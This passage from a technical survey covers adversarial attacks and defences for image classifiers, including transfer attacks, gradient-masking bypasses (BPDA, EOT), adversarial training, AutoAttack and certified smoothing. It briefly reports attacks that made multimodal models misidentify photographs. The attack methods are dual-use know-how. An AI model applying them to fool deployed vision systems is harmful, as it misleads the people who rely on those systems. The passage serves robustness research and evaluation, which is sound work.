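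max over x' of [ min over ‖n‖ ≤ r of J(x' + n) ].

In each round, RAP finds the nearby point where the loss is lowest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to move the image. PGN instead penalises steepness by maximising J(x) − λ‖∇J(x)‖₂. The gradient of that penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive, so PGN estimates them from the difference between two ordinary gradients. If u is the direction of ∇J(x), r is a short distance and b = λ/r, one such estimate gives the combined gradient

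(1 − b)∇J(x) + b∇J(x − r·u).

PGN mixes the slope of the loss at the current image with the slope a little way downhill. RAP averages 53.6% and PGN 70.6%. MEF, which samples the neighbourhood to approximate its worst points, averages 77.5%. All three evaluate more than one point per round, so their scores don't separate the benefit of flatness from that of averaging.

Other attacks transform the whole image, as DI-FGSM does by resizing and padding it at random. Many later methods average over N transformed copies, as Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, write it:

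g = (1/N) Σⱼ ∇J(Tⱼ(x)),

where Tⱼ is the j-th random transformation and ∇ takes the slopes back to the original pixels. BSR uses this rule as follows:

1. Cut the current image into blocks.
2. Put the blocks in a random order and rotate each one slightly.
3. Compute the gradient on the surrogate and trace it back to where each pixel came from.
4. Do this for 20 copies, average the gradients, and take a momentum step.

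Each block still shows a recognisable piece of the object, but the blocks are no longer in their original positions. A change that works only when, for example, a dog's head is in the top left corner will tend to cancel out.

L2T does not fix the transformation in advance. It has a set of candidates, such as rotation and scaling, and learns during the attack which combinations to apply to each photograph. OPS combines random operators with random perturbations of the image. In simplified form, its gradient is

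g = (1/N) Σⱼ ∇J(Tⱼ(x + δⱼ)),

where δⱼ is a small random change. A surrogate with a transformation placed in front of it is in effect a slightly different classifier, so OPS gets something like an ensemble of surrogates from one network. Sangxia Huang's attack had the same outline in 2017. OPS uses many more copies.

Liang, Cao and Xiao's attack, PIA, is even closer to Sangxia's. It moves the four corners of the image at random by up to 30% of its height and width, then solves for the eight numbers that describe the resulting change of perspective. Sangxia used the same eight-number family to come second in the contest, although Liang, Cao and Xiao write that earlier attacks of this kind overlooked perspective. Perspective did help in their tests. When they set the two numbers that control it to zero, leaving only shifts, rotations, stretches and slants, average success on eight undefended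 models fell from 80.7% to 77.0%.

DRA changes the surrogate instead of the image. It retrains the surrogate so that its gradients better match how the photographs of each class are distributed. DRA averages 86.4% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, more than any attack except OPS.

An attack that uses one surrogate can succeed more often than a plain ensemble attack that uses four. Wang and colleagues also ran a plain ensemble of the four convolutional networks, which had an average success rate of 66.8% across the 13 targets. Four of those targets were the surrogates themselves, and on the other nine the ensemble averaged 52.2%. On the same nine, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, MI-FGSM averaged 27.7%, BSR 64.4% and OPS 87.7%. The extra surrogates nearly doubled the success rate of plain momentum (MI-FGSM), but shuffling image blocks (BSR) with one surrogate raised it more.

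### Any wrong label and one chosen label

The benchmark also includes targeted runs of some of the same methods, with a wrong label chosen in advance for each photograph. These runs used 300 rounds instead of 10. The last two columns cover only the seven undefended models other than the surrogate.

| Attack | Non-targeted, all 13 | Targeted, all 13 | Non-targeted, seven undefended | Targeted, seven undefended |
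|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM (mixes in other visual styles) | 73.0% | 17.6% | 79.3% | 15.1% |
| DeCoWA (bends the image) | 74.4% | 23.8% | 81.8% | 25.9% |
| BSR | 74.0% | 23.6% | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| L2T | 76.4% | 56.6% | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 37.7% | 96.5% | 23.7% |

In the targeted runs, BSR's average is 50 points lower and OPS's is 54 points lower, even though those runs had thirty times as many rounds. The gaps would probably be wider with equal rounds, because an attack usually takes longer when it must reach one particular class.

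The drop is even larger for some attacks that work on a network's internal features. BFA is designed to suppress features that are important to the surrogate's classification. Its success rate averages about 71% when any error counts, but only 4.3% when the classifier must output a chosen label. Even against its own surrogate, it produces the chosen label for only 24.8% of photographs. Damaging the features of a terrier moves the image away from the label "terrier" but not toward any particular other label.

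The gap between targeted and non-targeted success rates varies by method. Against the seven undefended models, L2T produces the chosen label on 77.6% of photographs, only 8 percentage points below its rate for any wrong label. Everywhere, a method designed for targeted attacks, averages 41.3% in Wang and colleagues' results, well below L2T, although they call it the state of the art.

Defences again widen the gap between non-targeted and targeted success rates. Against NRP, L2T causes a wrong label on 80.2% of photographs and the chosen label on 2.7%. Against DiffPure, the rates are 42.1% and 2.9%. A defence that removes part of the change to an image may leave enough to cause an error, but rarely enough to cause the chosen one.

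OPS's targeted average of 37.7% looks unreliable. It scores 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, where no other attack in the comparison exceeds 0.2%. It also appears to do better against that network than against the undefended VGG-16, where it scores 19.7%. The evaluation may have counted any wrong label as a success for OPS on the defended models, which would explain these results, but this is only a guess. Wang and colleagues write that all the targeted attacks had limited success against defences, which does not fit these figures. On the seven undefended models, OPS does slightly worse than BSR at producing a chosen label.

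*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many studies of non-targeted transfer never examine which wrong classes the classifiers assign to the images. Wang and colleagues' averages don't show these classes either.

### Errors that were there before the attack

On the adversarially trained network, 17 of the benchmark's 27 gradient-based attacks score between 39.7% and 42.1%. Across all 13 models, the same 17 attacks have average scores ranging from 27.7% to 53.1%. Because attacks of such different strength score so similarly on this network, they probably don't cause most of its errors.

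The network comes from *Fast is better than free* (2020), which describes a low-compute form of adversarial training and reports clean ImageNet accuracies of 60.90% and 55.45% for two versions. Before any attack, these versions misclassify 39.1% and 44.6% of images. Wang and colleagues don't say which they used. The version with the 39.1% error rate fits better, because many attacks score less than 44.6% and an attack rarely corrects a model's mistakes. But both figures come from ordinary ImageNet images, and the contest's photographs may be easier. An error rate near 39% is not unusual for such a network; *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports a clean accuracy of 60.59% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

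If the clean error on the benchmark's photographs is also 39.1%, and every clean error remains an error after the attack, the scores look very different:

| Attack | Score on the adversarially trained network | Added by the attack | Share of correctly labelled photographs that it fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 0.6 points | 1% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 1.5 points | 2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.9% | 2.8 points | 5% |
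| BSR | 44.8% | 5.7 points | 9% |
| L2T | 48.6% | 9.5 points | 16% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 21.8 points | 36% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 31.7 points | 52% |

So nearly all of the typical 40% is probably clean error. The correction also changes how the attacks compare. OPS's raw score is 1.5 times MI-FGSM's, but OPS makes the network mislabel about 14 times as many of the photographs it had labelled correctly.

Randomized smoothing shows a similar pattern, with I-FGSM at 26.2% and many other attacks only slightly higher. If most of that is also clean error, returning every photograph unchanged would score about 5 points of average success from these two defences alone. I-FGSM gets another 7.7 points from fooling its own surrogate. In that case, nearly half of its 27.7% average would not come from transfer.

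Clean errors also exaggerate the gap between non-targeted and targeted attacks. They count as successes for a non-targeted attack, but a network that mislabels a clean photograph will rarely give it the target label. This effect matters most for the adversarially trained network, but it cannot explain much of the gap on DiffPure, where I-FGSM scored only 8.7%.

Reporting accuracy on clean images makes such problems visible, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends it. In *NatADiff* (2025), the error of nine models on clean images averages 5.7%. PGD's average success rate is 17.6%, but that includes 99.4% on the surrogate. On the other eight models, the average error is 7.3% with the attack and 5.7% without it, so PGD hardly transferred.

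A stricter remedy is to exclude images that the target misclassifies before the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) calculates success only over manipulated images that the target detector initially identified as manipulated. The disadvantage is that each target then has its own set of images, so a weak detector may be tested only on those that are easiest to detect.

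The missing baseline also makes some striking results hard to interpret. Liang, Cao and Xiao tried their attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-VL, which accept both images and text and were all several generations old by late 2026. They asked each system to name the main object in 100 altered photographs, and another language model judged the answers. Their strongest version succeeded on 79.3% on average. They list no result for the unaltered photographs, so some of the answers counted as successes might have been judged wrong without any attack. ImageNet's labels can be very specific, and a strict judge may count "a dog" as an error for an unaltered photograph of a Norfolk terrier.

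### Weak baselines and unequal budgets

Newer attacks in the benchmark often score lower than older ones. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks from 2022 or later, 9 score below the 52.7% of variance tuning, which dates from 2021. AdaMSI-FGM, from 2024, averages 39.9%, barely more than plain momentum. MaskBlock, a transformation attack from 2025, averages 41.8%, compared with 49.6% for random resizing, from 2018. Wang and colleagues conclude that some papers left strong earlier methods out of their comparisons, and that some transformation attacks looked good because their developers compared them with gradient-based attacks, which are generally weaker.

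In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues write that ensembles which adjust the weight of each surrogate, or otherwise coordinate the surrogates' gradients, beat simple averaging, and they name four such methods. In their results, however, simple averaging scores 66.8%, three of the four methods score lower, and the fourth scores only 0.3 points higher.

A newer method that is less successful than variance tuning may still be useful if it needs less computation. Variance tuning computes many gradients per round, so two attacks that both run for ten rounds can need very different amounts of computation. Liang, Cao and Xiao timed the attacks on one graphics card, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The success rates here are averages over eight undefended models, including the surrogate.

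| Attack | Copies per round | Seconds per photograph | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 20 | 0.73 | 77.1% |
| PIA | 20 | 0.74 | 82.9% |
| SID (resizes and blends parts of the image) | 20 | 1.22 | 82.2% |
| PIA mixed with SID | 20 | 0.96 | 85.5% |
| OPS | 200 | 6.31 | 93.2% |
| L2T | up to 225 | 8.13 | 90.9% |

OPS takes almost nine times as long as BSR and uses ten times as many copies. Some of its lead may come from averaging over more copies rather than from its choice of operators. Running BSR with 200 copies or OPS with 20 would test this. The 2017 contest allowed about five seconds per photograph, so at this speed OPS would have exceeded that limit.

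Mixing PIA with SID is a fairer test of variety because the total number of copies stays at 20, with half using perspective changes and half using SID. The mixture beats either method alone by about three points. Adding two more kinds of transformation didn't improve it further.

Small leads can be due to chance. Liang, Cao and Xiao repeated their attacks five times, and the standard deviation of BSR's success rate on a single model was as high as 0.81 percentage points. That measures only the randomness within the attack. The choice of 1,000 photographs adds more uncertainty, with a standard error of about 1.4 points for a success rate of 74% on one model. Comparing two attacks on the same photographs reduces this uncertainty, but PIA's lead of 0.7 points over SID is still weak evidence that PIA is the better attack.

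Wang and colleagues also found studies that never saved their adversarial examples as image files. An attack may produce a colour value of 109.6, but a standard 8-bit file stores only whole numbers, so saving the image rounds the value to 110. An attacker who submits files can't avoid this rounding, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving images as PNG or JPG before testing. Rounding moves each value by at most half a step, which should matter little when the attack can change values by up to 16 steps. JPG compression may matter more because it also discards fine detail.

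### Which photographs are easiest to attack

The choice of photographs can affect a success rate about as much as the choice of attack. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, noticed that attacks succeed more often on photographs with a small main object or weak texture. They combine the two properties in a score called object texture intensity. A filter finds how sharply the colours change from one pixel to the next, and another program marks the pixels that belong to the main object. The score is the sum of the changes within the object, divided by the number of pixels in the whole image. If an object fills 60% of the picture with an average change of 0.2, the score is 0.12. An object that fills 10% with an average change of 0.1 scores 0.01, so that image should be easier to attack. The score does not use the target or the surrogate.

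Liang, Liu and Pun ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images this way and ran six non-targeted attacks with a limit of 10/255. Average success was 13.39 points higher on the lowest-scoring tenth of the images than on randomly chosen images. The difference was 12.24 points against adversarially trained models. Variance tuning gained 14.4 points over plain momentum in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, so a study could appear to have made a similar advance just because it used easier images.

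Clean errors may also account for part of this effect. Liang, Liu and Pun explain it partly by saying that small objects and weak textures make an image hard to classify, and their formula counts every wrong label after the attack, including mistakes the model would have made anyway. The targeted results suggest that clean errors are not the whole explanation, because the easiest tenth raised targeted success by 6.79 points and clean errors can contribute very little to a targeted score. However, the targeted tests allowed changes of up to 16/255, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

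### What a fixed panel cannot show

An attack's average over the 13 models depends on which models are included, just as the contest's scores depended on who entered. BSR averages 94% on the three convolutional networks other than the surrogate, 77% on the four transformers and 54% on the five defences, so it would score higher on a panel with fewer defences. The ranking can also change with the scoring method. OPS has the highest average, but DRA has a better worst-case score, since its lowest rate on any of the 13 models is 70.8%, compared with 60.9% for OPS. Both minimums are on the adversarially trained network and include the same clean errors.

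Tests that look the same can give different results. Wang and colleagues used the 1,000 contest photographs, a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten rounds and a limit of 16/255, and so did Liang, Cao and Xiao. MI-FGSM fooled MobileNet-v2 on 53.4% of photographs in the first test and 82.7% in the second, while BSR's success rate against the transformer PiT was higher in the first test (79.9%) than in the second (60.7%). The two teams used different step sizes and image sizes, and may also have downloaded different versions of the networks. Wang and colleagues warn that recent versions of ResNet are more robust because their developers trained them on more heavily varied images. Published success rates are therefore hard to compare across papers, even when the networks have the same names.

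Researchers also know the panel in advance. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses the same five kinds of defence as Wang and colleagues, and the contest's photographs have been public for years, so developers can keep adjusting an attack until it does well on these images and models. In 2017 the teams had to submit their programs before they could see the final photographs or defences, so an improvement that worked only on known targets would have helped them little.

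Broader tests suggest that this is a real problem. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) tested attacks that use several surrogates in 17 settings, with more varied pairs of surrogates and targets. Existing methods failed to generalise to the harder settings, and adjusting the attack with queries to the target brought little or no benefit, contrary to earlier papers. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) tests 23 attacks against 11 defences, including Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service rather than one of the usual public networks.

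Transfer attacks are also a poor guide to how a defence would fare against an attacker with full access to it. In *Fast is better than free*, PGD with full access to the adversarially trained network and a limit of only 2/255 reduced accuracy from 60.90% to 43.43%, a loss of about 17 points. If the benchmark used that version of the network, most of the transfer attacks added less than 10 points of error to it, even though their limit was eight times as large.

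## Tests designed to break one defence

The attack programs of 2017 could not take a defender's preprocessing into account. Preprocessing that stops one such attack will probably stop many others for the same reason, so a hundred failed attacks may be little more evidence of a strong defence than one. An attacker who knows about the preprocessing can search for changes that survive it. By April 2018, about six months after the contest, researchers had published adaptive attacks on the methods behind its two best defences.

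### The winning denoiser

TSAIL put a second neural network, a denoiser, in front of the classifier to undo the attacker's changes (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*). The denoiser takes in the attacked image x', estimates the attacker's change, and subtracts it to give a repaired image D(x').

A denoiser can be trained to minimise ‖D(x') − x‖₁, the total difference in colour values between the repaired image and the clean one. At a limit of 16/255, a denoiser trained this way removed more than 60% of the attacker's change, but Inception v3 then labelled only 13.8% of the images correctly, slightly fewer than the 14.4% without a denoiser. Liao and colleagues found that the remaining change grew as it passed through the classifier's layers, and near the output it was almost as large as the change from the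 original attack.

They therefore trained the denoiser to minimise

‖F(D(x')) − F(x)‖₁,

where F(x) stands for the classifier's internal features close to its output. Training adjusts the denoiser and leaves the classifier alone. Accuracy on the same attacked images rose to 67.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.7% to 76.1%. A version that compared logits instead of features reached 69.2%. Oddly, its repaired images were further from the clean photographs in colour values than the attacked images had been. It seems to have worked partly by adding a helpful change of its own.

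The contest entry used the version that compares features. TSAIL trained a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers, using 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the four sets of logits.

In some of Liao and colleagues' tests, the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know that there was a denoiser in front of it. They call these tests "white-box", but acknowledge in a footnote that security researchers would call the attacks oblivious.

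### Random resizing and padding

The second-placed team, iyswim, relied on chance. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, process each photograph as follows:

1. Resize it from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size between 299 and 330.
2. Place it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels, and fill the rest of the frame with zeros.
3. Pass the result to an existing classifier.

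There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. For the contest, the team used sizes from 310 to 330, flipped each copy with a probability of one half, and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns.

On its own, the public adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 used in this defence classified only 0.9% of images correctly under Carlini and Wagner's attack with full access to the network. When Xie and colleagues resized and padded the same attacked images at random, accuracy rose to 98.8%. They then let the attacker know about the random step and attack 21 fixed resizing and padding patterns at once, which lowered accuracy to 86.1%. An ordinary Inception v3 did worse in this harder test, with 62.9% accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 32.8% against FGSM at 10/255.

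The strongest attack would take all 12,528 patterns into account. Xie and colleagues called this "computationally impossible", because searching for an image that fools the classifier under all of them at once would take extremely long and might never converge.

### Finding a gradient through a defence

Both defences have the form h(x) = f(g(x)), where g is the preprocessing and f is the classifier. If g is smooth and has no randomness, h is a longer neural network. Standard software can compute the gradient of h with respect to the original pixels, so the attacker can run PGD on h. TSAIL's denoiser is a preprocessing step of this kind.

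Other defences have no useful slopes to trace. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. One of their remedies is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get the loss, but computes the slopes as if g were some smoother function. When g returns an image much like the one it received, the simplest stand-in is g(x) = x. The attacker then uses

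∇h(x) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

A defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10. Both 103 and 104 become 100, so the true slope is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. BPDA computes a slope as if the rounded value changed with the original. If the classifier's slope at 100 is positive, the attack raises the original value from 103 by 1 per iteration, to 104, 105 and 106. At 106 the defence outputs 110, so raising the original value by 3 has raised the rounded value by 10. The slopes are only approximate, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

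For random defences, Athalye and colleagues use expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker tries to raise the loss averaged over all the random patterns t that the defence might draw. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[J(t(x))] = E[∇J(t(x))],

where E stands for the average over t. A sample of patterns is enough to estimate it. Suppose the average slope for one colour value is 0.1, and slopes for single patterns scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single pattern gives the wrong sign 37% of the time. The average of 10 patterns is wrong 15% of the time, and the average of 30 only 3%.

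The attacker also draws new patterns in every round. Athalye and colleagues think Xie's attack on 21 patterns did poorly because the changes overfitted to those 21. Sangxia Huang had already averaged gradients over random transformations in a contest entry, but to fool unknown models.

### What the tailored attacks found

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose developers reported robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) then attacked TSAIL's denoiser by running ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, which required no approximation.

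The table compares accuracy in the developers' own tests with accuracy under an attack made for the defence.

| Defence | Data | Developers' test | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL's denoiser, 4/255 | ImageNet | about 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, Inception v3 | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar methods | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
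| PixelDefend (moves the image to a more probable one nearby) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

The tailored attack on random resizing had a perturbation limit of about 8/255, tighter than the 10/255 in the developers' test. On ImageNet, the researchers also tried the harder task of producing a randomly chosen wrong label, and they succeeded on every image against both contest methods. Against random resizing, they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

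The contest entry averaged over 30 patterns and used an adversarially trained classifier, unlike the version of random resizing that was tested. Neither difference seems likely to have protected it. Averaging makes the output less random and so easier to attack with EOT, and the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 0.9% when it was attacked on its own.

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A model that combined this encoding with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept about 50% accuracy at the same perturbation limit. The developers had trained their model against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

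Developers can look for several signs of masked gradients in their own results:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- Transfer or query attacks do better than attacks with full access.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited attack fails on some images.

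Thermometer encoding showed the second of these signs before anyone broke it. Transferred examples reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%. Xie and colleagues' results may show the first sign, since FGSM did more damage to Inception v3 than Carlini and Wagner's attack did. But Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and resizing may undo such small changes even without any masking.

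### Whether the attacker would know

Liao and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are less likely than black-box attacks against systems in use, so resistance to black-box attacks is more desirable. Kurakin and colleagues accept that preprocessing fails when the attacker knows about it, but consider that it can be effective in practice when the attacker cannot see the model, and cite TSAIL's win as an example. In the same report, the iyswim team points out that attackers in the contest did not know about the team's random layers. The contest's rules assumed such attackers, so a white-box attack does not contradict a score earned under them.

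Athalye and Carlini reply that a black-box attacker can still know that a defence is in place, and lacks only its exact parameters. Any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present and try to get around it. Carlini and Wagner had earlier introduced the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences could not stop even this attacker. Athalye and Carlini add that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too.

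Later results on the denoiser support them. In the 2026 benchmark, the transfer attack OPS defeated it on nearly every photograph without using any knowledge of it. The denoiser therefore succeeded in 2017 partly because transfer attacks were weak at the time and partly because the attackers lacked knowledge of it.

### Adversarial training as a contest within training

Two of the nine ICLR defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both used adversarial training. The better known comes from Madry and colleagues, who train a network by solving

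min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and δ for the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the non-targeted attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result. In practice, each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on the current network to find a damaging change for each image.
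3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images.

Step 2 always attacks the network in its current state. TSAIL's denoiser was instead trained on a fixed set of attacks on networks without a denoiser, so its training included no attacks that took the denoiser into account.

PGD finds only an approximate maximum of the loss. If the attack used in training is too weak, the network can lower its loss just by learning to mask its gradients, which Kurakin and colleagues list as a key drawback of this training method. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in Madry's CIFAR-10 network. It kept 47% accuracy under attacks limited to changes of about 8/255, and they could not reduce its accuracy below the figure its developers had reported.

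Adversarial training takes a lot of computing. With seven PGD steps per batch, each update requires eight gradient computations instead of one. Liao and colleagues compared their denoiser with an Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks from several models, which takes less computing than PGD training. That network made about 200 passes through 1.2 million images, while the denoiser made fewer than 30 passes through 210,000, so the denoiser processed at least 38 times fewer images in total.

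Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on clean images, and in *Feature Denoising* it nearly doubled a network's clean error. It protects mostly against the kind of change used in training. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞ changes. It kept 66.5% accuracy against L∞ changes of 8/255, but only 9.1% when the L1 distance (the sum of all the absolute changes) was limited to 12. A network trained on L1 changes kept 52.0% in the L1 test and 35.5% in the L∞ test.

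### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and developers may not try very hard to break their own work. AutoAttack offers a fixed alternative that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy.** This version of PGD sets its own step size. It halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best image so far.
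2. **APGD with the difference of logits ratio.** The search is the same, but with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.
3. **Fast Adaptive Boundary.** This attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. **Square Attack.** This is the random search on class scores, which uses no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. The loss in the second attack is based on the ratio

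(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The attacker tries to make it negative. For the toy terrier model, with logits of 4, 3 and −2, the ratio is 1/6. If a developer multiplied all the logits by 10, every label would stay the same, but the slopes of cross-entropy with respect to the logits would shrink several thousandfold. The ratio would still be 1/6, so this kind of masking does not affect it.

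RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Each ranking uses one dataset, one distance measure and one limit on the size of the perturbation. For L∞ distance, the limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet limit is a quarter of the 2017 contest's maximum. AutoAttack does not adapt to unusual designs, so RobustBench restricts which models it ranks. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Random resizing would break the second rule.

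Robust accuracy has risen a good deal since 2018. Wang (2026) re-tested several of the strongest adversarially trained models in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. On CIFAR-10, a model by Bartoldson and colleagues correctly classified 93.7% of clean images and 74.1% of attacked ones, while Madry's network classified 47% of attacked images correctly under a similar limit. On ImageNet, models by Amini and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues correctly classified 58.5% and 58.3% of attacked images. Xu's model was also right on 78.5% of clean images, so robust models no longer have to be as inaccurate on clean images as they were in 2018. These are Wang's own measurements, made on 5,000 images for ImageNet, and can differ slightly from the leaderboard's.

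Wang also reports higher figures, 76.4% on CIFAR-10 and 60.6% on ImageNet, after replacing the last layer of such models. The new layer compares an image's features with class averages, some of which it computes from the other images in the same batch. Wang acknowledges that this obfuscates gradients, and designed attacks to get around the obfuscation. The gains are only about two points, and Wang chose the attacks as well as developing the defence, so a tailored attack by someone else could easily remove the gains.

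Even for ordinary adversarially trained models, AutoAttack does not always find the worst case. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published sets of attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image, so one run gives accuracy at every limit. They started each set empty and repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack brought the largest improvement per unit of computation on 17 defences. On the other 13 defences, at the usual L2 limits, the largest set lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack. One ImageNet model's accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest set. At the usual L∞ limits, AutoAttack still lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points more.

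More computation can only lower such an estimate. If a new defence already scores lower after a short test than an old one did after a long test, testing the new one for longer cannot reverse the ranking. Scionis and colleagues suggest using this to reject weak candidates early. But all the attacks in their collection rely on gradients, and they warn that it does not faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients.

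### A defence that is still hard to attack

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested preprocessing defences that compress an image and rebuild it before classification, in the hope that compression discards the attacker's changes. One of these, a compression model called Hyperprior placed in front of a ResNet-50, clearly masked gradients. Accuracy was 78.8% under white-box PGD at 4/255, almost the same as on clean images, and PGD did no better when the researchers replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise. When they instead used the gradient of a second network trained to imitate Hyperprior, a form of BPDA, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

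Compression models that invent realistic detail were much harder to break. At a high realism setting, one called CRDR fills in plausible leaves where compression has erased the texture of a tree. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under PGD with 10 steps and under a much stronger attack, which is PGD with 400 steps for CRDR and AutoAttack for two adversarially trained networks. Scionis and colleagues measured the AutoAttack results on a different sample of images.

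| Defence | Clean | 10 steps | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRDR, high realism | 62.0% | 36.1% | 19.2% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.1% | 16.2% | 7.7% |
| Engstrom's adversarially trained network | 62.4% | 33.2% | 32.2% |
| Network from *Fast is better than free* | 53.8% | 28.0% | 27.7% |

After 10 attack steps, CRDR with high realism looks slightly better than adversarial training. By 400 steps, it has lost nearly half of the accuracy it had left at 10, while the adversarially trained networks lose about a percentage point or less under AutoAttack. Räber and colleagues compare the two defences only at 10 steps, which makes CRDR look stronger than it is. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, 400 steps reduce CRDR's accuracy to 1.3%.

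Realism seems to help. Part of its advantage comes from better accuracy on clean images, but the high-realism setting also kept 31% of its clean accuracy at 4/255, compared with 17% for the low-realism setting. Räber and colleagues conclude that masked gradients do not explain this advantage, because the loss was about equally jagged at both settings. But the loss was also about six times as variable as for the classifier alone, so gradients through CRDR are probably poor at both settings, and a better attack might push accuracy well below 19.2%. When the researchers put CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, it lowered the accuracy of every one.

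Defences that use diffusion models to repair images are even harder to test because they need so much computation. One took over an hour to process 100 images, while CRDR took 1.5 seconds. Räber and colleagues still reduced the diffusion defence to about 20% accuracy in a small test at 8/255. Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018 that a defence is not more robust than another just because it takes ten times as long to attack.

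### Upper limits from attacks, lower limits from proofs

If an attack fools a model on 60% of images within a given perturbation limit, the model's accuracy under that limit is at most 40%. A failed attack doesn't establish a minimum accuracy, because another attack might succeed. Athalye and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, since an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that there is none. Tailored attacks usually give tighter upper bounds on accuracy than AutoAttack, but their results depend on the attacker's effort and skill.

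A certified defence comes with a proof that sets a lower limit on the model's accuracy under attack. If attacks reduce a model's accuracy to 55% and the proof guarantees correct labels for 40% of the images, its true worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 55%. Athalye and colleagues left two defences with such proofs out of their study.

The best-known certified method for large networks is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, with a standard deviation of σ for each colour value, classifies every copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the classifier gives that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance r, the noisy copies move with it, but most of the old and new clouds of copies still overlap. In the worst case, the share falls to

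Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. This stays above one half, so the label cannot change, as long as

r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, the label is safe up to a distance of 0.64 when p = 0.9 and 1.16 when p = 0.99. The proof makes no assumption about the classifier or the attacker's search method, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything except the noise the defence will draw. Random resizing also averages over random choices, but nobody has a comparable formula for how much its average can change when the image changes.

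The defence can only estimate p from a sample, so certifying an image takes thousands of classifications, and there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the certified distance is only about 3.8σ when the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of error. More noise increases this distance but makes the photographs harder to classify. The certificate also suits L2 distance much better than the L∞ limits of the contests. On a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, an L2 distance of 0.64 covers a change to every colour value only if each changes by less than a third of one colour step.

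## What studies of deployed systems show

Commercial products are harder to attack than most contest models. The owner hides the model and may process each input before the model receives it. The product often returns several labels or a sentence instead of one label from a known list, so researchers have to decide what counts as an error, and their success rates depend on that decision.

### Commercial image services

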